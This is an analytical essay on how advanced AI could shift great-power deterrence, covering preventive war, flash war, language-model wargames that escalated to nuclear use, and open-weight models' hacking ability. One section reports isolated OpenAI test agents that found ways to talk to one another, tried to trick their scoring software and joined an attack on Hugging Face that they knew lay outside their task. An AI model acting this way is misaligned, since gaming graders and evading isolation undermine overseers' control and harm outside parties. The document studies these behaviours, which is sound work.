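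A great-power war would be less final than the other two endings, because the survivors would probably still know how to build AI and might face the same race again a few decades later. The model also has no ending in which several powers remain and none can dominate the others, because it rules out cooperation. If cooperation is possible, great powers might build superintelligence together, or sabotage each other until they agreed on a treaty. A winner might also give away its advantage, though few governments have done anything similar.

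One can expect most leading states to seek dominance and still doubt that any will achieve it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the leading state tries to dominate and a 25 per cent chance that it tries to share control. If a rushed bid for dominance avoids catastrophe 20 per cent of the time and a shared project does so 80 per cent of the time, the chance that one state ends up in control is 15 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for shared control and 65 per cent for catastrophe.

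The model predicts much less if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. AI Scenarios warns that these weaker systems might still produce weapons that undermine mutual assured destruction, but it does not forecast who would benefit.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single agent that has the final say in the world. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) quotes his definition of it as "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". A singleton could stop wars or arms races because nobody could defy it. It might be a superintelligent AI, a world government or a political movement, and it need not look like any government people know.

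Empires have dominated large regions for long periods, but none has controlled the whole world or lasted forever. Zweibelson attributes this failure to the limits of human intelligence and suggests that AI could remove those limits. The result might be an end to war, or a terrible war between those who had a working singleton and those trying to build their own.

A singleton would lock in its own rule rather than today's states, and many of the earlier arguments about sovereignty would become irrelevant. It could preserve today's borders, merge countries or let every town declare independence, as long as nobody could challenge it. Whether there were 200 governments or 20,000, none would be fully sovereign over its territory.

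### Why the lead might never be decisive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear state that takes sensible precautions. The defender can build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its control systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker would have to defeat all of these measures on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real arsenal. So even a country with a far larger economy and far better conventional forces could not safely invade such a state.

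Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help someone turn a society against itself. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against that, since a country could keep all its missiles and still lose control of its own politics.

Others reply that people cannot know what a superintelligence would find difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people who guess at this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to be uncertain whether deterrence will survive, but it doesn't show that deterrence will fail, because even an AI much cleverer than any human would still have to find a quiet submarine in an ocean.

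The leading power would also have to build what its AI designed. If an American AI designed a nearly perfect missile defence and factories needed three years to produce it, China, if it were one year behind, would have the same design two years before the system was ready and could use that time to work out how to get past it. Faster factories would shorten the delay, and the American AI would keep improving, so slow production does not guarantee that China would catch up. Spying might help China more, since stealing the model could wipe out the American lead in a day.

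Another argument that one power will prevail concerns the long run. For a balance to last, hostile states would have to keep improving their AI for centuries without any of them getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest, or every state that did would have to decline to use its advantage. Even a small yearly chance of a decisive gap would eventually produce one. But this argument holds only if the yearly chance never falls close to zero, which it might if weapons stopped improving or the powers became friends. One power's dominance would also have to last once it had begun.

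Richard Ngo, who has researched AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, has suggested that unipolarity, meaning a world with one dominant power, may seem natural partly because centralised outcomes are easier to imagine. Describing a lasting balance means explaining how dozens of states act toward each other, which is harder than describing one winner. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives soon involve either a government working closely with the AI companies or taking them over, or one AI escaping control. If Ngo is right, forecasters' agreement on centralised outcomes is only weak evidence that such an outcome will occur.

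In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo argues that centralised systems are more efficient but distributed ones are more robust. A dictatorship can act quickly, but an enemy who deceives or captures the dictator may gain control of everything. Ngo admits that robustness is hard to define mathematically, because it means coping with events nobody predicted. A model of an AI race can therefore easily leave it out. One reader replied that only a single centre is stable, since a leading AI would never let another overtake it. That is a reason for the leader to try to stop its rivals, but it doesn't show how the leader would succeed.

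### Russell's prediction

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument around 1950. He predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century either a single government would rule the world with a monopoly on major weapons, or a catastrophe would have destroyed civilisation or all human life. He also thought that once Russia had enough atomic bombs, its quarrels with the West would lead to an atomic war.

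By 2000 Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons, no nuclear war had occurred, and no world government existed. The United States was then so much stronger than any other country that many people spoke of a unipolar moment, but it could not have disarmed Russia without intolerable losses.

Russell's prediction may have failed by luck, but the failure still counts against his view. Suppose that in 1950 someone thought two views equally likely. On Russell's, there was a 90 per cent chance that one of his outcomes would happen by 2000, and on a calmer view the chance was 20 per cent. None of them happened, which had a 10 per cent chance on Russell's view and an 80 per cent chance on the other. That person should therefore lower their credence in Russell's view from 50 to about 11 per cent. Someone who began much more confident in Russell could reasonably think that the world had been lucky, especially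 during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Russell seems to have underestimated how far leaders would come to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles made this easier to accept, because they strengthened the threat of retaliation while no country built a reliable defence against it. People who expect AI to upset the balance are predicting that military technology will now change much faster, so Russell's mistake doesn't refute them. But he could think of only a few ways for an alarming situation to end and overlooked the possibility that it would continue, and a list of three endings to the AI race might have the same fault.

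### Attacking before it is too late

Belief in a decisive advantage could cause a war even if the advantage turned out to be impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that expected to be at a rival's mercy in two years might attack now, even if its engineers were wrong about the danger. Such a preventive war differs from a first strike in a crisis because the attacker need not think the rival is about to attack.

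Fearon (1995) gave the standard explanation for such wars. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. But a state about to become overwhelmingly strong cannot easily guarantee that it will keep the deal. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) applies this to a country about to fall hopelessly behind in AI, which might accept a promise of good treatment if anyone could enforce it.

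A simple condition for attacking is

q × r × L > C

where r is the chance that the leader would otherwise take away the follower's independence, L is what the follower would lose, q is the chance that the attack would stop the leader for good, and C is the cost of the war. Take L as 1,000 and C as 300. If the attack is certain to work, the follower attacks when r is above 30 per cent. If it has only an even chance of working, r must be above 60 per cent.

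*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same doubts as MAIM's critics about whether an attack would work and what the consequences would be. It also predicts that many officials would hesitate to start a war over research that looked harmless, and that many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so their estimate of r may be low. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and argues that an attack would become more likely if everyone could see one country's AI rapidly improving itself. Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND among those who think it least likely.

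In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also give a rival good reason to fight to prevent it, and its developers good reason to fear losing control of it.

### What could make a promise believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy their independence, even if it gained the power to do so. The follower's fear, r in the formula, combines three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to crush its rivals. If a follower thinks each is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, r is about 34 per cent, and the follower attacks in the example where success is certain. Reducing only its belief in American aggression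 to 60 per cent brings r down to 29 per cent, and it doesn't attack. If the follower were already sure of the other two, American promises would have to bring that belief below 30 per cent to prevent an attack. Imperfect reassurance may therefore be enough while rivals are still uncertain about the technology.

A large sacrifice would not necessarily reassure them. An aggressive government waiting for its chance to dominate has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked, so it would sacrifice just as much to look harmless. A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise is better in principle. The United States could, for example, put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it threatened another country's survival. But dominating the world might be worth far more than any penalty, and a state that succeeded might be able to take the assets back. Even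 if a president is sincere, successors may not keep the promise, and power may change what a government wants.

More ambitiously, the United States could make itself unable to break its promise by building AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, or that refused to help crush other countries even on government orders. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that there were no secret unrestricted systems and that the approved ones would not help build unrestricted successors. Making the restriction survive every new generation of AI might also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the systems' goals.

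Cotton-Barratt proposes that countries share power over AI as well as its benefits. A Chinese government that received cheap medicines from an American superintelligence would still depend on American goodwill, and many governments value power for its own sake. An AI that both sides trusted might eventually judge whether each had kept its commitments and enforce those judgments. Cotton-Barratt thinks such an AI is a long way off and expects the danger to grow before it is ready.

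Shared control would have to survive a member's attempt to leave. If the United States could withdraw and restart its own project, China would have the same reason to attack as before. If the common institution were strong enough to stop the United States, it would be close to a singleton created by treaty. Member states could keep their borders and most of their laws, but they would give up the right to arm themselves as they pleased.

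### Betting on a patron

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have less influence over the outcome. AI Scenarios argues that they can neither compete in the race nor reliably stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the equipment to make them, but the superpowers would probably replace these suppliers within a few years.

A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but these are poorly suited to stopping AI research. France can threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, which is easy to recognise. If it threatened retaliation for dangerous training runs, nobody would know exactly which runs would trigger it, and France could not carry out the threat in stages. The United States might reasonably doubt that France would risk its own destruction over a training run.

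Many middle powers might therefore make what AI Scenarios calls the Vassal's Wager, allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. For the wager to succeed, their patron would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a great-power war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If the patron has an even chance of getting there first, and each of the other three conditions has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the wager has only about a 17 per cent chance of success.

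The bargain looks better for now. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme, and offered money and energy in return for access to advanced models. Chatham House, the London research institute, describes it as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That description is fair while the United States still needs what the Emirates can offer, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if American AI could provide its own energy technology and wealth.

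Staying out of both camps is also difficult, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), because states depend on foreign trade, finance and technology much more than they did during the Cold War. But the paper also describes a role for "technological swing states" that act as intermediaries between the superpowers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to become strong in some part of the AI industry and to gain more from using AI than from inventing it. These hopes are more realistic if AI improves slowly and rivals stay close together. If advanced models start building better ones, the countries that own them may soon have little reason to bargain with the others.

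## Does deterrence hold at machine speed?

Two countries could fight a war that neither wants even if neither gains a decisive lead. Each might attack because it expects the other to, and fast weapons leave little time to check whether it is right. Deterrence keeps the peace by making governments afraid of war, but a frightened government may also decide that waiting is too dangerous.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

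The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The man knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot even sooner, and the burglar knows that too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

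Suppose that countries A and B must each decide tonight whether to strike. The results for A are:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −20 | −60 |

B faces the same choice with the same numbers. Neither can gain from war, since the attacker loses 20 even if a surprise attack succeeds. If A were sure that B would wait, it would wait too. Let x be the probability A assigns to B striking. On average, A then loses 100x by waiting and 20(1 − x) + 60x, or 20 + 40x, by striking, so striking is the better choice once x is above 1/3.

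Faster weapons might let the attacker destroy more of the other side's forces before it could use them, reducing the attacker's loss from a successful surprise attack to only 5. The loss from striking would then be 5 + 55x, and the threshold would fall to 1/9.

A lower threshold is dangerous because x includes the chance that the other side will attack out of fear. A might see an 8 per cent chance that B's leaders are reckless enough to attack regardless and, if they aren't, a 5 per cent chance that they wrongly believe A is about to attack. Together these come to nearly 13 per cent. A can tolerate that risk with the slower weapons, but it exceeds the 11 per cent threshold for the faster ones, which gives A a reason to strike. B's leaders can work this out, so they now have good grounds to expect an attack, and the two governments may end up at war although both probably wanted peace.

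More generally, if a surprise attack costs the attacker a, being surprised costs b, and a simultaneous exchange costs c, the threshold is

a / (a + b − c)

Speed matters only if it changes these losses. If both sides had secure second-strike forces, all three losses would be equal and the threshold would be 1, so striking first would never leave a side better off. Schelling therefore thought that a stable balance requires each side to be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green quote this condition in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), their study of AI and nuclear weapons.

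AI could make second-strike forces harder to hide. Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because they are hard to find and to track for long enough to hit. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could help an attacker search huge amounts of sensor data, and that autonomous vessels could follow submarines. They caution that a disarming strike requires knowing where all the missiles and submarines are at the same moment, which is much harder than finding one launcher.

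The historical record is fairly reassuring. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. But governments in past crises had days or weeks to think, so their restraint is weaker evidence about a crisis that lasts ten minutes.

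### Flash war

A "flash war" is one that automated systems start or escalate before people can stop it. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has done much to popularise the term, which comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent at their lowest point, more than half of it within a few minutes. A large automated sale, and fast trading programs that passed the same contracts back and forth, had helped drive prices down. The fall stopped after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

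A similar spiral could happen in war, but a flash war requires rules that escalate as well as fast machines. Suppose two automated forces face each other across a border, and each answers an attack with 20 per cent more force than it has just suffered. After 20 exchanges, the latest attack is 38 times the size of the first. If each force instead answered with 20 per cent less, the latest attack would be about 1 per cent of the size of the first, and the clash would fade. Speed doesn't change either result, but it determines whether the 20 exchanges take three weeks or 20 seconds, and so whether anybody has time to give new orders.

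Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a state can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, it does something it never intended, because of a malfunction, a human mistake or poor control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing an enemy's red line. Automation could cause either. A drone might misidentify its target, or it might follow its instructions correctly in a situation that nobody foresaw. People who supervise such systems also tend to trust them too much (automation bias).

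Comparing war with markets makes war look both safer and more dangerous than it is. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, and in 2010 the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No authority can halt a war or undo it in the same way. Low prices also bring buyers back to a market, whereas heavy losses may make an army want revenge.

Trading programs can act on each other instantly because they are connected to the same market, but most weapons have to travel. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a drone may need hours to reach a distant target. Cyberattacks are the closest military equivalent to fast trading and the hardest attacks to interrupt.

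No flash war has happened, so the analogy can't establish how likely one is. RAND research for the US Air Force found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail without being the main cause, which suggests caution about blaming speed alone. It also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict. The payoffs above likewise suggest that existing tensions matter. A threshold of 1/9 does no harm between countries that put the chance of attack at one in a thousand, but it could be disastrous for two countries already close to war.

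### Letting a machine retaliate

Speed could also strengthen deterrence, because a fast enough reply would remove the benefit of surprise. If both countries could launch automatically on detecting an attack, a surprise attack would always turn into a simultaneous exchange. A country that struck first would then lose 60 instead of 5, the same as if it had waited and been attacked. The threshold would rise from 1/9 to 1.

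Automation could also make a threat easier to believe. In the inequality p × D > G, the weak point is often p, the chance that the victim retaliates. A president whose country already lies in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities as well, and an attacker might count on that. A machine programmed to retaliate would fire anyway. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Such a threat deters only if the enemy knows about the machine and doubts that anyone would switch it off in time.

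Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to countries that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike. Rulers who fear a coup might also like it, because they would need to trust fewer officers with the weapons. There are partial precedents. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts the last step still needed people. North Korea passed a law in 2022 requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. That may mean standing orders to officers rather than a launch by computer.

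The danger comes from false warnings. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real surprise attack in any year, and a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 25 years. Because real attacks are so rare, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, so a machine programmed to fire on such an alarm would have retaliated for an attack that had not happened.

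The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how reliable a machine would need to be. A surprise attack that causes a loss of 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year causes an average loss of 0.1 a year. If automation prevented all such attacks but sometimes started a war by mistake, causing a loss of 60, it would be worth having only if it made fewer than one mistake in 600 years. If both countries had such machines, either could start the war, so each would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1,200 years. The warning system in the example makes a mistake every 25 years. Nobody could prove that a machine met the higher standard, because there have been no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

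A human check doesn't solve this problem either. If leaders already thought there was a one in ten chance of an attack that week, the same alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be real, assuming false alarms were no more common than usual. But jamming, military exercises and nervous crews may well make them more common in a crisis. Petrov would have found it harder to act on his doubts if he had been expecting war.

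Horowitz and colleagues point out that some automation can give leaders more minutes to think, by processing warnings sooner and carrying orders more reliably. A country could therefore automate its sensors and communications while keeping the decision to fire slow.

### Wargames with people

Because no hyperwar has taken place, researchers have tried to learn from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one that RAND ran with human players and imagined autonomous forces in a crisis in East Asia. The speed of these forces led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had to act.

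Traditional deterrence mostly required people to understand other people. Deterrence between partly automated forces adds more ways for understanding to fail, according to DefenceTalk's summary of the study. An admiral has to guess both what the enemy's commander wants and what the enemy's software will do if a ship comes too close. One game can show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

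A later set of crisis games had a stronger design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran them in early 2023 as a randomised trial in which players faced a rival with differing levels of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that these levels had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever AI the rival had. This is some evidence that human leaders won't panic merely because a rival has more AI. It is little evidence about flash war, because the players still made the decisions themselves, at human speed.

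### Wargames between language models

Language models allow many more games because they can play both sides without tiring. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. Some built up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear strikes. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

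Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a more elaborate tournament with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, Payne gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more drastic, and only the side responsible would learn that it was a mistake.

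The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats rarely produced restraint, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. In one game, two copies of Claude mostly believed each other's threats but still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

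GPT-5.2 played very differently when it had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without one and seldom used nuclear weapons, but with a deadline it won six games out of eight and crossed the nuclear threshold every time. If this held more widely, a model that seemed cautious in peacetime tests might become reckless in a crisis that left only minutes to decide. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone made the difference.

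All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini's case resembles Schelling's worry, and the other two resemble Sagan's.

The game's rules partly explain this violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but the scoring did not count civilian deaths. A player trying to win therefore had a strong incentive to escalate one step further than its opponent, though a real president who did so could get the country destroyed.

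A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country each model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

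In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

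The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five models agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who each asked once could therefore get different recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

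Repetition accounts for some of the difference between the two studies. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of games that long would include a strike. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's scoring and from hostility building up over a game.

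None of these simulations tests machine speed, because the program waits for both sides before each turn and a model never has to act before it finishes reasoning. The simulations also leave out most of what makes up a state, such as generals who object and voters who might die. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and multiple-choice questions rule out ordinary moves such as a private message or a conditional offer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before such games can provide more than anecdotes.

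The simulations are better evidence of what a model might advise in a crisis than of what states would do, and they don't support a prediction that states using AI would go nuclear in 95 per cent of crises. If a staff officer asks a model for options, its tendency to suggest nuclear threats could influence even a president who keeps full control of the weapons. The simulations also give reason to doubt that a model that answers safely once in a test will do so the next time.

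### Software that acts without orders

The attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of AI agents acting on a large scale without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It gave investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

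An error in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents tried to trick the software that would score them, and the attack seems to have been mostly a search for information about how that software worked. Once some agents had found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined them. Of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board, more than 90 per cent soon took part. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but went ahead anyway, partly to help the other agents.

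The limited lesson for military planners from this is that telling software to stay within its task and trying to keep its copies apart may not be enough to control it. Agents can also divide up work and recruit each other faster than a human supervisor could read their messages.

Deterrence cannot prevent an attack that no government decided to make. The formula p × D > G describes a government that weighs gains against losses, but no American official had decided to attack Hugging Face, so no threat against the United States could have prevented it. If the target had been a Chinese power grid, Beijing might reasonably have taken the attack for a deliberate American one. An incident closer to that case has already happened between friendly countries. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

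We can learn much less from the incident about war between states. The agents faced no enemy AI that could fire back, had no weapon that could kill anyone, and were in a test that asked them to break into software. METR mainly investigated the week from 7 to 13 July, OpenAI redacted some details, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful under other conditions.

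### Human control of nuclear launch

The most widely accepted safeguard is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised this in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

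These promises rule out the most dangerous kind of automated retaliation, but other countries can't easily check that anyone is keeping them. Inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from them whether a person will give the launch order, and no nuclear state is likely to show a rival its launch software. The promises also allow AI to prepare the warnings and options that a leader sees. A president with six minutes to decide and one recommendation on the screen has little more than formal control over the decision.

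The promises also don't cover conventional weapons. Two automated fleets could sink each other's ships before either government knew a battle had begun, and people would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons when they were already at war. A rule that machines must pause after the first exchange, like the five-second pause in Chicago, might give people a chance to stop the fighting. But each side would have to trust the other to pause too, since whoever kept shooting would have an advantage.

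### A line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi also said AI should remain "always under human control".

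A channel like this could ease the reciprocal fear of attack. In the earlier example, A put the chance of an attack at nearly 13 per cent, just above the threshold at which it would strike. A call explaining that a strange cyberattack came from a runaway program could lower that estimate to 10 per cent, which would be enough to keep A from striking. But a government planning an attack would make the same call. In Payne's games, a side that had escalated by accident had no way of proving it. A real government could offer records of what its software had done, but it would have to reveal secrets to an enemy during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

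The channel was still mostly a plan soon after the summit. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share. VOA reported that the next round of talks was expected in November.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that a likely trigger for notification would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should be told quickly if either affected the systems that control nuclear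 weapons.

Even a good channel would be too slow to stop a fight that lasts 20 seconds. It would be useful afterwards, when people decide whether to treat the damage as an accident or the start of a war. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The channel also connects only two countries. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, while 50 countries with automated deterrents would form 1,225. If every pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental war each year, the nine could expect one about every 280 years and the 50 about every eight years. Most pairs of countries have no quarrel, so the true risk would be lower in both cases. But if cheap deterrents broke large states into many small ones, far more pairs of governments might mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

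## Who could afford a credible deterrent?

Whether a hyperwar deterrent would preserve existing states or break them up depends partly on whether it stays scarce or becomes cheap enough for a province.

A newcomer would have to pay for four things: an AI model that can plan and carry out attacks, the computing power to run it, weapons that do serious damage, and a way to keep enough of these working after an enemy strikes first. The model is by far the easiest to get.

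### Downloading the model

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and customers can use those models only under the companies' rules. Several Chinese companies release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A province could get one for free, so price matters less than how much worse the model is than the best closed one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no model scored significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI thinks this may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.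 *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Skill at breaking into computers matters more here than general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier.

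Other estimates are close to these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model that far behind can manage tasks about half as long as the best models can.

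*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two government institutes, showed a much wider gap. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in software inside the Chrome browser. The best models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any program, but Kimi K3 did this with none of them. Yet Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

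The testing company Vals found a much smaller gap on simulated networks than the two institutes did. In its test, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of its objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones"), which cites WIRED. In mid-2026 open-weight models were further behind at turning flaws in well-maintained software into reliable attacks. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "nothing open-weight is close" to Anthropic's Mythos at this task.

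A small state could punish an attacker by targeting hospitals, water works and payment companies, many of which have poor security, while a great power trying to disarm its enemies would have to get into military systems, which governments usually protect better. Open-weight models may therefore spread the ability to punish sooner than the ability to disarm, and the fragmentation argument depends on that. But a small state's deterrent would also run on computers, and a great power with a better model might break into them first.

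### What a six-month lead is worth

A copy of the 1945 atomic bomb could still destroy a city today. A hacking tool becomes obsolete much faster, because it usually relies on a flaw in someone else's software and stops working once the owner fixes it. Suppose the best closed model finds a flaw now and an open-weight model could find it six months from now. If the owner installs a fix within a month, the province never gets to use the flaw. If the owner runs a power station and takes two years, the province has 18 months to attack.

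The companies with the strongest hacking models are trying to give defenders this head start. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to verified customers. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Almost any government could afford that if OpenAI let it use the model.

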